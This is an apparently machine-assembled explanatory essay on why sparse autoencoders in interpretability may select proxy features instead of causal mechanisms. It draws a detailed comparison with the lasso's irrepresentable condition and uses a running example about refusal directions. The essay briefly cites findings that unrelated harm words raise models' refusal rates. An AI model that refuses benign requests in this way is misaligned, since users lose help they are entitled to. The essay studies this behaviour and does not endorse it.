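# Why sparse dictionary learning may select proxies instead of mechanisms

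## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what would count as a proxy?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. At every step, the language model holds a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a large set it learned in training. Researchers hope that each part stands for something the model computes with, such as a language, a topic or the intention behind a request. They use the method to find these parts and to strengthen or weaken them. It spread from about 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings.

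A sparse autoencoder may learn a feature that is active whenever the model behaves in a certain way but contributes nothing to that behaviour. Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. When two variables are correlated, the lasso sometimes keeps the one that merely accompanies the cause and drops the cause. Sparse autoencoders use a very similar calculation, so they may have the same problem, although the two methods differ in important ways.

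### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns every token into an activation vector, a list of numbers whose length is the dimension of the layer. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use, the main stream of activations has 768 dimensions.

One might expect each of these numbers to have a meaning of its own. Some do, but many respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, that is, in fixed patterns across all the coordinates at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model stores its features in this form. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in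 *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

x = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_N a_N

Here x is the activation vector, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and vᵢ is how strongly the text expresses that feature. For most features on most texts, vᵢ is zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the sum might contain the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", and little else. From here on, "feature" means a direction that the network itself uses to represent something, whether or not any tool has found it.

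The hypothesis has decent support. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the old finding that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands at "queen". They also argue that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. But the hypothesis remains unproven, and researchers have not agreed on its exact form. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a possible exception, a direction along which a network stores the cosine of an angle. The strict form of the hypothesis predicts that doubling the activation along a direction gives more of the same thing, but here it gives a different cosine, perhaps an impossible one.

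Elhage and colleagues showed on tiny networks that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, at oblique angles. Similarly, a layer of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 features at right angles to one another, but more at oblique angles. Features at oblique angles interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like faint activity in the others.

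*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five feature directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while directions further apart have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation on each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting a small constant and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1. This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, each at strength 1, because their sum is 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The activation vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were weakly active, so any method that prefers few active features will report feature 2, which is absent. Recovery therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how close their directions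 are.

Storing more features than dimensions is much easier in high dimensions than in a plane. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at once, on the order of k² log N dimensions are enough to store N features and read each one back with a simple projection. Because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A slower, non-linear method of reading them back needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions.

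Whether large language models do this is harder to establish. *Representational Capacity* (2026) takes as direct evidence that researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever trains an autoencoder decides how many parts it has. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active part per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering its parts densely over the space, without revealing any structure.

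### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder maps an activation vector x to a longer list of numbers z, and the decoder maps z back to an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets many entries of its input to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a learned unit whose direction is a column of D. The columns of D form the dictionary, and each column is an atom. For a given input, z is the code, and the latents that are nonzero in it are the support. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for what the latent is supposed to capture, which makes it hard to ask whether the two differ.

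Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a great many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, S(z) penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. In the L1 version, which Bricken and colleagues used, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values in the code, the same penalty as in the lasso. The TopK version of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty, and its encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. In the JumpReLU version, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, each latent has a threshold below which it is set to zero, and S(z) is the number of latents that remain active. The L1 penalty also pulls the surviving activations towards zero, a side effect that the other two versions avoid.

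Sparse autoencoders vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 latents, trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

The loss compares x with its reconstruction but doesn't measure how the language model goes on to use x. A direction that varies a lot in the data is therefore worth including in the dictionary even if no later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a latent might capture only a pattern in the input text that the network never uses, so they checked some latents separately by removing them and observing how the model's predictions changed.

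The main exception is *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which put the reconstruction x̂ back into the language model and trained the autoencoder to leave the model's output unchanged. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this end-to-end autoencoder needed about 28 active latents per token to preserve the model's predictions as well as an ordinary autoencoder did with 69. This suggests that an ordinary autoencoder uses a good part of its active latents for things that barely affect the predictions. However, the end-to-end autoencoder matched the model's later-layer activations much worse, so it may reach the right output through computations the original model does not perform. Adding the later layers' activations to the loss largely fixed this, with 37 active latents per token.

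### Mechanism and proxy

A direction matters to a behaviour if changing the activation along it changes the behaviour. Let F(x) be some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a request, as a function of the activation vector x at one layer, with all later layers left as they are. Two common edits are steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to x, and ablation, which sets a latent to zero and so subtracts its contribution. For small edits, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measure the effect by attribution, which multiplies the edit Δ(x) by the gradient of F at x and averages over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

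A mechanism is a direction that, when changed, alters the behaviour through the model's later computation. A proxy is a direction whose activation correlates with the mechanism's in the data, but changing it either doesn't alter the behaviour or does so only through a part it shares with the mechanism. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for classifiers trained on activations, where a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

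Suppose a language model has a direction m for harmful intent and a direction s for violent vocabulary, and its refusals depend on m but not on s. Assume for now that the two directions are at right angles. Violent words usually accompany harmful intent, but not always. "How do I kill a frozen process?" activates s without m, while a polite request for help getting into a neighbour's email account activates only m.

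Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts carry harmful intent and the model refuses exactly those. Violent words, which activate s, occur in 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and 30 of the 900 harmless ones. The model therefore refuses 75 per cent of the prompts on which s is active (90 out of 120) and about 1 per cent of the rest (10 out of 880). Although s predicts refusal well, adding it to a harmless prompt's activation never causes a refusal, and removing it from a harmful prompt's activation never prevents one. Removing m prevents every refusal, so m is the mechanism for refusal and s is a proxy. s is still a true feature of the imagined model, which may well use it to choose words for its replies. It would be the mechanism for that behaviour, so a direction is a proxy only with respect to a particular behaviour.

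The clean split between the roles of m and s is an idealisation. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that appending one unrelated harm word to prompts raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points in all eight models they tested. There is still some support for separate directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request.

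### Where a proxy can get in

In the example, someone who trains an autoencoder and looks for the cause of refusals can end up with a proxy because of a fault in the dictionary, the code, or their choice of latent.

The dictionary may contain no atom for m, only a mixture such as (m + s)/√2. A latent with this atom is hard to judge. Steering with it causes refusals because each unit of the atom contains 0.71 units of m, and a researcher could take that as proof that the latent represents m. But s contributes nothing to the effect, and if the encoder uses the same direction, the latent will also fire on the question about the frozen process. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such mixtures in artificial data where they knew the true features. One source is hedging, in which an autoencoder that has too few latents, or allows too few to be active, mixes correlated features together.

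A latent can fail to track a feature even when its dictionary atom points in exactly the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that the encoder may never activate such an atom when the feature is present. This can happen through absorption, where a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its direction. The encoder can also activate a latent when its feature is absent. If m and s had a cosine of 0.6 and the encoder read s by projecting onto s itself, an input containing only m would register as 0.6 units of violent vocabulary. Garg and colleagues explain that the encoder and decoder can differ in this way because reading a feature cleanly requires a vector orthogonal to the directions of the *other* features, which is generally not the feature's own direction.

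Finally, even if the autoencoder is faultless, the researcher may pick the wrong latent or misname the right one. The usual way to name a latent, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, is to show a language model some texts on which the latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and ask what concept the active ones share. Gao and colleagues describe how this can go wrong with a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score. In the running example, the texts that most activate s would be full of threats and weapons, and most would be refused, so "harmful request" would be a natural label.

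Selection by rank has the same flaw. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks latents by their statistical association with the answer selected 39 of them. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

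More data of the same kind may not help. If violent words had occurred in all 100 harmful prompts and in no others, the records of activations and refusals would fit a model that refuses because of s just as well as one that refuses because of m. The danger of mistaking a proxy for the mechanism is greatest when researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover concepts nobody had thought to look for, as Peng and colleagues recommend, because they have no prior idea of the mechanism to check the discovery against. A physics project, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), guards against this by testing whether each latent is associated with a concept, then whether it tracks that concept rather than a correlated nuisance variable, and only then what effect removing it has.

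### The correspondence with regression

The kinship with the lasso is closest when the dictionary is fixed and there is a single input. The task is then to choose the code z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Calculating the code for a known dictionary, which Bricken and colleagues call the "inner problem" of dictionary learning, is a lasso regression. The atoms are the predictors, the activation vector is the response, and the code is the list of coefficients. The coordinates of the activation vector correspond to the individual observations in an ordinary study, such as patients or households.

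| | Lasso | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A measured outcome | The activation vector of one input |
| Predictors | Measured variables, given in advance | Atoms, learned in training |
| Observations | People, samples, years | Coordinates of the activation vector |
| Coefficients | One per variable, of either sign | The code, normally without negative values |
| Selected variables | Those with non-zero coefficients | The support |
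| Similarity of two predictors | Correlation across observations | Cosine between two atoms |
| How the coefficients arise | Minimisation for each data set | One pass through the encoder |
| Place of the behaviour | Can be the response | Absent from the loss |

The correspondence matters because there is theory on when the lasso selects the right variables. Roughly, its selection is reliable only under the irrepresentable condition, which requires that the relevant variables do not reproduce any irrelevant one too well. An autoencoder differs from the textbook case in several ways, though. Its encoder only approximates the solution to the minimisation, using one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method deliberately, because they were concerned that a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

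A sparse autoencoder also learns its predictors, from billions of inputs, and this introduces a second kind of correlation. For one input and a fixed dictionary, only the angle between atoms matters. During training, it also matters how often two features are active on the same inputs. The directions m and s can be orthogonal and still occur together nine times out of ten. The lasso's theory assumes fixed predictors, so it doesn't predict which dictionary is learned in that case.

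The lasso and the autoencoder also differ in their response variable. Someone looking for the causes of refusal, with a list of candidate variables, can make refusal the response in a lasso, but an autoencoder's response is always the activation vector. Even if the autoencoder never selected a wrong atom, it would recover the features that make up the activation, including both m and s, without showing which one the refusals depend on.

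## When does the lasso pick the wrong variable, even with unlimited data?

Suppose that an outcome y depends on a few of p candidate variables, each of which adds to it in proportion:

y = Xβ + noise

The matrix X has a row for each of n observations and a column for each variable, and most of the coefficients in β are zero. A variable is relevant if its coefficient in β is not zero. The lasso estimates β by the coefficients b that minimise

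(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ|bⱼ|

Raising λ shrinks the coefficients and sets more of them to exactly zero. The factor 1/2n is a convention that keeps the later formulas short.

*Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery* (Wainwright, 2009) distinguishes between whether the lasso predicts y accurately, whether its coefficients are close to β, and whether it selects exactly the relevant variables. An estimate can do well on the first two criteria and fail the third, because an irrelevant variable with a coefficient of 0.01 hardly affects the predictions or the overall error in the coefficients.

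The λ that gives the best predictions is the wrong one for selecting variables. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) cites a proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that the lasso selects many irrelevant variables with this λ. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data, so they tend to select too many variables. The extra variables do little harm to forecasts, but they mislead anyone who reads the selection as a list of what y depends on.

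### How an irrelevant variable gets in

The trouble comes from shrinkage, and a short derivation shows how. Scale all variables to mean 0 and variance 1, and let r = y − Xb be the residual, the part of y that the fit leaves unexplained. Let cⱼ be the covariance of variable j with the residual. Moving bⱼ away from zero by a tiny amount δ lowers the squared-error term by at most |cⱼ|δ and raises the penalty by λδ. At the minimum no such move can pay, which gives two conditions:

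cⱼ = λ · sign(bⱼ) for every selected variable

|cⱼ| ≤ λ for every variable left out

In ordinary regression, the residual has no covariance with the variables in the model. In the lasso, it has a covariance of λ with each of them, because the shrunken coefficients leave part of each variable's effect unexplained. The lasso can then select an irrelevant variable that resembles this unexplained part.

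Now suppose that the lasso has selected exactly the relevant variables, with the right signs, and that there is so much data that the noise averages out. Write β₁ and b₁ for the true and estimated coefficients of the relevant variables, C₁₁ for the correlations among these variables, and C₂₁ for the correlations of the irrelevant variables with them. The first condition determines how far the coefficients fall short:

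β₁ − b₁ = λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)

The residual is the sum of the relevant variables weighted by these shortfalls, so its covariances with the irrelevant variables are λ C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁). By the second condition, none of them may exceed λ in size. Dividing by λ leaves

|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1

for every irrelevant variable. This is the irrepresentable condition. Each row of C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of one irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones. To check the condition, take these coefficients, reverse the sign of any that belongs to a relevant variable with a negative effect on y, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

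The condition doesn't depend on λ or n. A larger λ leaves more of y unexplained, but it raises the threshold for a variable to enter the model by the same factor. More data gives better estimates of the correlations without changing them. The condition depends on the signs of the true coefficients, but not on their size.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turned this into theorems about large samples. They count the lasso as successful if it correctly identifies which coefficients are zero and the signs of the rest. The strong form of their condition requires every total to be at most 1 − η in size, for some fixed η above zero, while the weak form only requires every total to be below 1. For a fixed set of variables, they proved that under the strong form the probability of success approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided that λ falls towards zero more slowly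 than 1/√n. They also proved that this probability can approach 1 only if the weak form holds in all large enough samples, even if someone who knows the answer picks the best λ for each data set. The condition is therefore almost both necessary and sufficient, since the two forms differ only when a total approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The guarantee also covers cases with many more variables than observations. With normally distributed noise, p can grow almost exponentially with n. Zhao and Yu could not prove that the condition is necessary in that setting, but Wainwright showed that, at any sample size, if some total exceeds 1 and the noise is symmetric around zero, the lasso gets the signs right with a probability of at most one half, whatever λ is. Tardivel and Bogdan (2018), in *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, add that this probability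 is zero without noise, so the lasso can succeed in such cases only when the noise happens to help.

### An example with three variables

Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with 1,000 observations of two independent variables, X₁ and X₂, and a third that is mostly a blend of them:

X₃ = ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂ + ⅓e

Here e is independent noise, and all the variables have variance 1. The outcome depends only on X₁ and X₂. X₃ has a correlation of 0.67 with each of them, which is not extreme.

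When the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total for X₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. X₃, the irrelevant variable, has the largest covariance with y, at 3.33, compared with 2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. If an analyst lowers λ from a value so high that nothing is selected, X₃ is the first variable to enter the model, and it never leaves.

The penalty favors this mistake. If we start from the true coefficients, raise the coefficient of X₃ from 0 to a small number t, and lower those of X₁ and X₂ by ⅔t each, the predictions change by only ⅓te. This adds t²/18 to the squared-error term. The sum of absolute coefficients falls by 4t/3 − t = t/3, so the penalty falls by λt/3. For small t, the penalty falls by more than the squared-error term rises, because t² shrinks faster than t.

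With unlimited data and any λ between 0 and ⅔, the lasso's coefficients on X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. As the sample grows, the analyst can lower λ, and the coefficients approach their true values of 2, 3 and 0. The predictions also become as good as they can be, but X₃ stays in the model at every positive λ in this range.

If the true coefficients are −2 and 3 instead, the total for X₃ is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0. Including X₃ would still allow a smaller coefficient for X₂, but X₁ would need a larger negative one, so the penalty would not fall. With a suitable λ, the lasso correctly drops X₃. The correlations among the three variables are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from them alone whether the lasso will select the right variables. That also depends on the signs of the unknown coefficients.

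The problem is much easier when only one variable is relevant. The total for an irrelevant variable is then just its correlation with the relevant one, which is below 1 in size unless the two are copies of each other. In the refusal example from the previous section, harmful intent (m) and violent vocabulary (s) have a correlation of 0.80 across the 1,000 prompts. If refusal is the response and both m and s are among the candidates, the lasso can select m and drop s. It might choose s if the observations are few and noisy, but more data would correct this. An error that persists with unlimited data requires at least two relevant variables and an irrelevant one that is correlated with more than one of them.

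### How often the condition holds

Zhao and Yu proved that with q relevant variables, the condition holds whenever every correlation is at most c/(2q − 1) in absolute value, for some constant c below 1. The limit 1/(2q − 1) is 0.33 for two relevant variables, 0.05 for ten and 0.016 for 32. They remark that the limit soon becomes too small to meet in practice. It can't be relaxed in general, because if every pair of variables has a correlation of −1/(2q − 1) and all the effects are positive, the total reaches −1.

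However, much larger correlations can be harmless if they have the right pattern. If every pair of variables has the same positive correlation r, the total is qr/(1 + (q − 1)r), which is below 1 whenever r is below 1. With ten relevant variables and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.91. The condition also holds if the variables form a sequence and their correlation shrinks by the same factor with each step between them, as it might for successive measurements.

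Small correlations can make the lasso pick the wrong variable if they form the wrong pattern. Zou gives an example with three relevant variables, which have correlations of −0.39 with one another, and one irrelevant variable, which has a correlation of only 0.23 with each of them. When all the effects are positive, the total is 3.14. It is this large because the negative correlations make the relevant variables partly cancel one another, so the lasso has to leave larger shortfalls to keep each covariance at λ.

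To get a sense of how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many combinations of p and q, and counted how many satisfied its strong form when all effects are positive:

| Candidate variables | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 44.9% | 8.9% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
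| 64 | 68.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

With 4 relevant variables out of 32, the condition usually holds. With 32 out of 256, the same proportion, it usually fails, and with 64 out of 256 it failed every time. These percentages depend heavily on how the matrices are drawn. Zhao and Yu's method amounts to measuring p independent variables only p times, which produces strong accidental correlations and nearly redundant variables. Real data could satisfy the condition more or less often. The table is better evidence that the condition gets harder to satisfy as the number of relevant variables grows, even if they remain a small share of the total, than it is for the exact percentages.

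In another simulation, they checked whether the condition predicts the lasso's behavior in samples of ordinary size. They generated 100 designs with 32 variables, 5 of them relevant, and 100 observations, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. The condition failed in 67 of the designs. The lasso almost always found the true model at some value of λ when the largest total was below 0.8, and almost never did when it was above 1.3. The success rate changed most steeply around 1, as the theory predicts.

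### Independent variables and strong effects

If the candidates are independent of one another, the lasso is safe with unlimited data, because the underlying correlations are zero and so is every total. But in a finite sample, even independent variables have small accidental correlations, and these can add up.

A rough calculation gives the amount of data needed to limit chance correlations. Each relevant variable leaves a shortfall of about λ in the residual. An irrelevant variable's covariance with the residual is therefore a sum of q small chance terms, with a standard deviation of about λ√(q/(n − q)). There are p − q irrelevant variables, and the largest of p − q normal draws is typically about √(2 log(p − q)) standard deviations from zero. For all these covariances to stay within λ of zero, n must be larger than roughly 2q log(p − q) + q.

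Wainwright had proved in an earlier version, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006), that this is almost exactly right. For independent, normally distributed predictors the threshold is

n = 2q log(p − q) + q + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of finding the right signs goes to 1 if n is above the threshold by any fixed proportion and λ is suitably chosen. It goes to 0 if n is below the threshold by any fixed proportion. With 10 relevant variables out of 1,000, the threshold is about 149 observations. If the predictors are correlated but satisfy the irrepresentable condition, the number of observations that Wainwright proves sufficient grows with 1/η², where η is the margin by which the condition holds, so halving η quadruples that number.

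Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, studied what happens when a sizeable fraction of the variables is relevant. Their main simulation had 1,000 independent variables and 1,010 observations. Two hundred of the variables had a coefficient of 4, the rest had a coefficient of zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the variables by their ordinary least-squares coefficients would put the 200 relevant ones on top practically every time. Yet on average the lasso had found only 32 of them, or 16 per cent, when it selected its first irrelevant variable. By the time it had found all 200, an average of 15 per cent of its selections were irrelevant.

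The rough calculation above accounts for this well. With q = 200 and n = 1,010, the accidental covariances have a standard deviation of about 0.5λ. An irrelevant variable's covariance therefore exceeds λ in size if it lies more than two standard deviations from zero, which should happen for about 35 of the 800. Those 35 would make up 15 per cent of the 235 variables selected. Wainwright's formula requires about 2,875 observations in this case, more than the 1,010 used, so the two results agree.

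Su and colleagues proved that when the numbers of observations, variables and relevant variables grow in proportion, the lasso can't find nearly all the relevant variables while keeping the share of irrelevant ones among its selections near zero. This holds however strong the effects are, and even without any noise. They attribute it to "shrinkage noise". The lasso shrinks the coefficients of the variables it selects, which leaves part of their effects unexplained. When many strong variables are in the model, these unexplained parts together act on the remaining variables like a large random disturbance. Larger coefficients also need a larger λ for screening, which increases the disturbance. A penalty that counts the non-zero coefficients causes no shrinkage, so it avoids the problem when effects are strong enough. But finding the best solution then means searching through subsets of variables,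 which is infeasible when there are many variables.

This limit can also appear when fewer than a hundred variables are relevant. Su and colleagues tried 18 strong effects among 1,000 variables with 250 observations, slightly fewer than the 267 that Wainwright's formula requires. When the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13 per cent of its selections were false.

### Remedies and what they cost

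The simplest remedy is to run the lasso and then discard small coefficients, much as a JumpReLU autoencoder sets weak latents to zero. In the three-variable example with λ = 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 removes X₃, whose coefficient is 0.3, and keeps the other two. Tardivel and Bogdan proved that if the true coefficients are large enough, some cut-off selects the right variables under a weaker requirement than the irrepresentable condition. The weaker requirement is that every other set of coefficients giving the same noise-free outcome has a larger sum of absolute values. In their simulation with 300 independent variables and 100 observations, the plain lasso almost never succeeded with 20 relevant variables, while the success rate with a cut-off approached 95 per cent as the coefficients grew. However, someone has to choose the cut-off, and it removes real but weak effects along with the false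 ones.

Zou's adaptive lasso reduces the shrinkage of variables that look important. It starts from a first estimate of the coefficients, such as ordinary least squares, and gives each variable a penalty of λ divided by a power of the size of its first estimate. It therefore hardly shrinks variables with large first estimates and heavily penalizes those with small ones. Suppose the first estimates in the three-variable example are 2, 3 and 0.1, and the power is 1. The penalties are then λ/2, λ/3 and 10λ. If only X₁ and X₂ are in the model, the covariance of X₃ with the residual is ⅔(½ + ⅓)λ = 0.56λ. X₃ would need 10λ to enter, so it stays out.

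Zou proved that with a good first estimate and a suitable λ, the adaptive lasso selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if the irrepresentable condition fails. He tested this on the example with correlations of −0.39 and 0.23, increasing the sample from 60 to 300 and reducing the noise. The share of data sets in which the ordinary lasso found the true model at some λ stayed between 51 and 55 per cent. For the adaptive lasso with a power of 2, the share rose from 73 to 100 per cent.

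But the adaptive lasso's guarantee requires a first estimate that converges to the true coefficients. Ordinary least squares can't supply one when there are more variables than observations, because it has no unique solution. Zou suggested using ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, but left open whether the guarantee would still hold. The adaptive lasso also predicts worse than the lasso when the signal is weak. In a simulation with 20 observations and 3 relevant variables out of 8, the adaptive lasso's median relative error was 0.26 at low noise, compared with 0.41 for the lasso, but 0.34 at high noise, compared with 0.28 for the lasso.

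The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, addresses a different weakness of the lasso, its tendency to pick more or less arbitrarily between near-copies. It adds a second penalty, (μ/2) Σbⱼ², which is smallest when near-copies share a coefficient equally, so it tends to keep both. This makes the selection more stable, but it can also make it harder to separate a cause from the variables that accompany it. The elastic net doesn't repair the failure that Zhao and Yu describe, and it can even cause it. With true coefficients of −2 and 3, the ordinary lasso correctly left out X₃ because the shortfalls of X₁ and X₂ cancelled. The squared penalty shrinks the 3 more than the −2, so the shortfalls no longer cancel. At λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, the covariance of X₃ with the residual is 0.11, which exceeds λ, so X₃ enters.

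Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed repeating the selection on many random subsamples of the data and keeping only the variables that are selected often. This gives some control over the number of false selections in samples of realistic size. They also proved that a variant, in which each run also varies the penalty at random from one variable to the next, can select correctly even where the plain lasso can't. As restated in *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013), this result requires that no small group of variables is close to redundant, and that the smallest true coefficient exceeds a bound that grows with q to the power 1.5, where q is the number of relevant variables. Going from 4 to 16 relevant variables thus makes the bound eight times as high for the same λ.

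This result requires the random penalties, because without them the lasso can select the wrong variable consistently. If the plain lasso is run on many subsamples of the three-variable data, it will select X₃ in nearly all of them, since the condition fails in each subsample just as it does in the full data.

Near-copies cause the opposite error. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) analyses a case with two equally good stand-ins for one important variable, and a less important variable that has no stand-ins. As the sample grows, the lasso picks each stand-in in about half of the subsamples and the less important variable in nearly all of them. Stability selection therefore ranks the less important variable first, because selections of the more important signal are divided between its two stand-ins. Faletto and Bien instead group correlated variables and count how often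 the lasso selects any member of a group. This restores the signal to its proper rank, but no longer identifies which member of the group is responsible for it. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) transforms the variables so that they are uncorrelated before applying stability selection, and shows that this makes the selection more stable in the same setting.

### A correct selection is not a cause

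All these guarantees concern the variables with non-zero coefficients in the true model for the given candidates. If the cause of y is not among the candidates, a proxy for it has a non-zero coefficient in that model, so a method that selects the proxy has made no statistical error.

Suppose that the refusals in the running example depend only on m, so that y = βm + noise, but the analyst has measured only s. If s is unrelated to the noise, its coefficient in a regression with unlimited data is

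Cov(s, y) / Var(s) = β · Cov(s, m) / Var(s)

This coefficient is zero only if s and m are uncorrelated. In the example, the model refuses exactly the prompts with harmful intent, so β = 1. Of the 1,000 prompts, 100 have harmful intent, 120 contain violent words and 90 have both, so the coefficient is (0.09 − 0.10 × 0.12) / (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.74. This is the difference between the refusal rates with and without violent words, 75 and 1 per cent. More data of the same kind will not move it towards zero. If the other candidates are unrelated to refusal and none is a copy of s, the irrepresentable condition holds, and the probability that the lasso selects s approaches 1 as the sample grows. A variable that is a consequence of refusal, such as an apology in the reply, would also have a non-zero coefficient.

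A stand-in may even predict the outcome better than a genuine cause does. In Faletto and Bien's model, the outcome y depends on a hidden variable Z with coefficient β_Z and on a measured variable with coefficient β_k. Both variables have variance 1. The analyst also has a stand-in for Z, which equals Z plus noise of variance v. Faletto and Bien proved that, when each is used alone, the stand-in predicts y better than the measured cause exactly when β_Z²/β_k² is greater than 1 + v. If β_Z is 1.5 and β_k is 1, this holds for any stand-in whose correlation with Z is above 0.67. A forecaster limited to one variable would then be right to choose the stand-in, but ranking candidates by how well they predict would put a variable with no effect of its own above one that influences y.

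A researcher whose autoencoder has no atom for m may be in the same position, with only stand-ins to regress the refusals on. Changing s reveals that it is a stand-in. If the coefficient of 0.74 were a causal effect, adding s to the activations of 100 harmless prompts would produce about 74 refusals, but in the imagined model it produces none.

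## Does the same condition decide which latents fire on an input?

Suppose training is over and every feature of the language model has its own atom in the dictionary. If an activation vector x is the sum of k of these atoms, each scaled by a positive strength, does the autoencoder activate the k corresponding latents and no others?

If the encoder minimised the L1 loss exactly, which latents fire would depend on a slightly weaker form of the irrepresentable condition, weaker because latents can't be negative. But the encoder only approximates the minimum, so it makes errors even where the condition holds.

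### How many sparse codes fit

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can express the same vector in many ways. Whether only one of them is sparse depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes, each with at most k active latents, gave the same vector x, subtracting one from the other would give a dependency among at most 2k atoms. This is impossible if the spark exceeds 2k, so x then has at most one code with k or fewer active latents. In the pentagon example, any three directions in the plane are dependent, so the spark is 3, and only codes with a single active feature are guaranteed to be unique at their level of sparsity.

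Computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, so researchers often use the coherence μ instead. This is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. The sparse code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

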